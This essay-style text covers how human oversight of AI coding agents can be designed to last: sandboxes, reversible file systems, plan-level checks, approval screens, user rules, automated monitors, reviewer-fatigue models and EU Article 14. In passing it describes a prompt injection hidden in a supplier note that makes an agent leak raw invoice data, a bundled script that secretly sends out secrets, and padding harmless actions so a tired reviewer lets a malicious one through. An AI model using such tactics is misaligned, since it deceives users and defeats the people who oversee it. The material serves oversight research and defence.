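The second possibility would make some careless approvals less worrying, because 57 percent of the developers said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed. A developer who is watching can stop an agent that is going wrong, but a command that deletes the wrong folder may finish before anyone can interrupt it. Anthropic's early and late figures are relevant to the third possibility, but they compare different people. A stronger test would randomly assign developers to see either five or 50 ordinary prompts before the same dangerous one, in a project they cared about, and would count everyone who started, including those who quit.

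## Designing human oversight that people can sustain

Coding agents ask for approval so often that few people can read every request properly, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. In response, designers have removed the need to ask, asked less often but about larger decisions, let users write rules in advance, or handed routine review to an automated check. A product can combine several of these approaches, but the evidence for each is different.

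### Removing the need to ask

The first step in Cranor's framework is to ask whether a person has to do a task at all. An agent doesn't need permission for a step that cannot do lasting harm. Designers can prevent such harm by isolating the agent from anything valuable or by making its actions reversible.

Suppose Ben's agent works in a sandbox that holds only a copy of his website. It can run any command there without endangering his photographs. This protection doesn't depend on Ben's attention, so it is as good on the 300th command as on the first. Deciding what to put in the sandbox is the hard part. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Among the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 41 involved a sandbox that was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tests, and the agent then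 kept asking to rerun the command outside, which pushed users to turn the sandbox off. An agent can also delete or leak anything in the sandbox.

The same paper presents YoloFS, a file system that makes an agent's changes reversible. It holds the changes in a separate area and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the result. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Reading a secret is irreversible, so YoloFS still prompts the user about sensitive files. If a malicious component tries to read Ben's private key during a routine build, Ben gets a question about that key, which is much easier to answer than a question about the build command.

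In 11 tests, an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects. Claude Code, working through YoloFS, detected and reversed the damage in eight tests but treated the damage as normal behaviour in the other three. For example, one script copied a project's source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected these changes, but the researchers did not test whether people would spot a deleted folder in a long list of changes at the end of a session.

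On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 responses from the user, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex also needed 0.4, because it uses a sandbox. A script played the user and allowed everything, so these figures don't measure the quality of the answers. Reversibility also covers fewer actions than isolation, since YoloFS can restore a file but cannot recall an email or a payment.

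### Asking about larger decisions

A designer can also have the agent ask users to approve a whole plan or stage of the work. Users of Claude Code reject these far more often than single commands. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should ask. They first watched eight people supervise agents, who typically checked the result, looked for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers' model places checks to minimize the expected total time these steps take.

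If the agent makes a mistake at step 5 of a 30-step task and Ben checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 26 steps. If he checks after every ten steps, he finds the mistake after step 10 and the agent redoes six. This adds two checks, which are wasted when the agent makes no mistakes.

In an experiment with 48 people, the model's intermediate checks cut the average completion time by about 14 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks save time, but weak evidence about safety, because Zhou and colleagues studied mistakes that people could repair. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 5, a check at step 10 comes too late to save the file.

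Some experienced users seem to have moved toward this kind of supervision on their own. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Showing consequences

Asking people fewer questions helps only if each question includes the information they need to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, gives an example. A user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request is forbidden only because of what happened several steps earlier.

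The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55 percent | 92 percent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43 percent | 90 percent | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33 percent | 88 percent | 39 seconds |
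| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24 percent | 86 percent | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and it is uncertain whether arranging those facts around the consequence helped further. After adjustment, the arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about four. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the log and the consequence screen, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests with each.

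Even good screens take time to read. At 33 seconds each, Ben would need more than four and a half hours to read 500 requests, but only 11 minutes to read 20. The volunteers in the experiment also had good reason to stay alert, because half the requests were unsafe. A developer who sees one unsafe request in a hundred may soon stop reading even good summaries.

### Letting users write rules

A person who writes a rule in advance can decide calmly, without an agent waiting for an answer. They need to think about the rule only once, and it still applies when they are tired. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background.

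Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model reviewed the actions first. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data.

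| Measure | Approved each action (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Wrote rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 60 percent | 54 percent | 40 percent |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated review in this experiment allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Its 54 percent therefore measures the participants' decisions, not the performance of a check that can refuse an action by itself. The difference between participants who wrote rules and those who approved each action was statistically reliable, but the difference between rule writers and participants with automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

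People mostly used the rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67 percent of the excess actions that the assistant asked about, while the group that reviewed every action case by case allowed only 40 percent. If the rule writers had also allowed 40 percent when asked, they would have blocked about 61 percent overall, slightly more than the case-by-case group. The weakness was in how people answered the prompts, since the few "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

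Yan could not determine why the rule writers approved so much. They may have felt that their rules had already protected them. Participants in all three groups said they felt similarly high control, so a feeling of control is a poor measure of protection. The experiment put no real money or data at risk, and people might welcome some of the excess actions. For example, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

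Narrower rules might work better. For example, Yan suggests that a user could always allow messages to one familiar recipient while the assistant keeps asking about new ones. But software has to recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort tools into categories by their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have left alone. Rules about exact file locations, as in YoloFS, avoid this problem but require the user to know where the important files are.

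### Handing routine review to software

An automated check can examine the thousandth command as closely as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. When Claude Code's check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approval. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the check detected that the agent had tried to use a role with full administrative control. The case shows what the check can do, but it may not be typical, since companies tend to publish their successes.

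The check does much worse when the command looks innocent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an agent that runs check-deps.py, a script that came with the project. The script reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out, but nothing in the command reveals this. On one set of such tasks, Claude Code's built-in check failed to prevent harm in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. Replacing it with CAPER, the researchers' own system, which also considers a command's effects, cut the figure to 6.9 percent.

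This does not contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands. The comparison shows how much a check depends on the information it receives. Without a report of the commands' effects, the model behind CAPER also blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions. Making a poorly informed check stricter therefore mostly replaces missed dangers with false alarms. The researchers tested their own system on tasks they chose, so other teams still need to repeat the comparison.

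Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company that follows this advice has to work out how many of these reviews one person can do well.

### Oversight as a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs out. The chance that the reviewer correctly judges the nth action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

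where C is the number of actions the reviewer can handle before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger among the first 25 actions, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this to 125 sample actions, two thirds of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. An AI guard scored each action and showed the reviewer those above a chosen level of risk. With C at 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, and 42 percent when he saw only the riskiest 64 percent. When he saw even fewer, more dangerous actions got through again because the guard allowed too many without review.

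An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by placing a malicious action after many harmless ones. In the model, if there are 50 harmless actions and a strict guard shows the reviewer 88 percent of them, the attack has about a 40 percent chance of success. If the guard shows only 26 percent, the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails, but the attacker can overcome this by adding more harmless actions.

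Turan assumed the model's fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result that more review can reduce safety follows from that assumption. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session. The model shows how extra review could do harm, but a company cannot use it to decide where to set its limit.

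Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, five of them dangerous. Ben can review all 500, or only 20 selected by an automated filter, including four of the dangerous ones. Assume that he catches 5 percent of the dangerous actions in the full list and 17 percent of those in the short one.

| What Ben reviews | Dangerous actions included | Assumed hit rate | Dangerous actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
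| 20 selected actions | 4 | 17 percent | 0.68 |
| All 500 actions | 5 | 5 percent | 0.25 |

The short list loses its advantage if the filter finds only one of the five dangerous actions, because Ben then stops an average of 0.17. The same is true if his hit rate on the long list stays above 13.6 percent. That is the average for all of Anthropic's testers, so the case for the short list depends on attention falling in long sessions. This comparison also counts all dangerous actions equally, whatever harm they would do. If the one action missing from the short list would delete a company's customer records, reviewing everything might be better even if Ben stops fewer dangerous actions on average.

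Both arrangements let most of the dangerous actions through. If the filter blocked its 20 actions without asking Ben, it would stop four dangerous actions and 16 harmless ones. Ben could then release the harmless ones, but at his assumed hit rate he would also release about three of the four dangerous ones. He might be much more careful than Anthropic's testers were if he had a short list in which one action in five was dangerous. A new experiment could test this, and that is probably the most useful thing it could measure.

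### Why an agent has no equivalent of a passkey

Passkeys succeeded by removing a decision that people made badly, and agent designers would like to do the same. But the browser only has to check whether a page's address matches the one stored with the passkey, which has an exact answer.

For an agent, the software would have to compare each action with what the user wanted, and no complete record of that exists. Ben asked for a change in how his website displays dates. He did not say whether the agent could also change the dates stored in the database, and he may not have thought about it. Other people might disagree about what to allow. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and the other 22 refused.

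Software can handle parts of the problem with exact comparisons, such as whether a file is inside the project folder, a recipient is on a list, or a payment is below 100 dollars. As with the browser's check, somebody has already stated the limit in a form a computer can compare. The invoice request, though, would pass a check of the recipient and the tool. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. Given a written policy, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. That is useful, but passkeys would not resist phishing if the browser missed one in ten fake addresses.

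### The case for keeping people

One reason to keep people involved is that when an agent deletes a customer's records, somebody has to answer for it, and a program can't. But it is fair to hold a person accountable only if they could have prevented the harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the power to act. A developer who approves 300 obscure commands a day is close to that position. A manager who decides which systems the agent may reach, and who can shut it down, has more control.

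People are also independent of the system they review. A trick that fools both an agent and the AI model that checks it may not fool a person who knows that the accounts department never sends files outside the company. Evidence for this advantage is limited so far. Anthropic's testers rarely stopped a dangerous command that the automated check had missed, but they had no inside knowledge.

Another reason is that people need to keep their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only monitor a machine lose the practice they need when it fails. If Ben has not repaired a database himself for two years, he may not be able to take over from his agent, or even recognize that he should. But clicking "Approve" gives him little practice, so this argument supports doing some work by hand more than it supports permission prompts. Neither Anthropic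 nor Yan measured whether people's skills declined.

The three reasons don't determine when a person should review an agent's actions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system and of compliance with rules. A company could have an engineer closely examine 20 past actions every Friday, including some that the automated check allowed. This would be too late to prevent harm from those actions, but the engineer would have time to think and could correct the check before the next week.

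### Green's critique

Governments often require a person to oversee decisions made with algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that require this oversight, including for tools that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. Even so, he found, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the official who made the final decision.

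Permission prompts are open to the same criticism. A company can point out that the user approved a command, even if the prompt gave him no way of knowing what the command would do. Green's evidence comes from algorithms that inform decisions about people, so we can't use it to estimate how often users would catch an agent's bad commands. The experiments with agents give some support for the first flaw he identifies, but they also show that screen design can make a large difference.

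Green proposed that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could proceed. This procedure may be too slow for a company whose coding agent changes every month, but it is reasonable to expect evidence from the company too. It could plant harmless test commands that look dangerous and count how many its developers refuse. If they refuse one in seven, the company should not describe their approval as a safeguard.

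### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
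- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These requirements partly answer Green, because they cover the system's design as well as the presence of a person. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of them. In Wu's survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were no more careful in their approvals than others, and a person who knows about automation bias can still be too tired to resist it. Article 14 also sets no minimum hit rate. The effect of these requirements will depend largely on whether regulators ask for tests with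 real overseers or accept a paragraph in the manual, as the Orange Book's evaluators apparently did with the user's guide.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 probably won't apply to Ben's coding agent even then, because repairing a website is not a high-risk use. It could apply if an employer used the same agent to rank job applicants.
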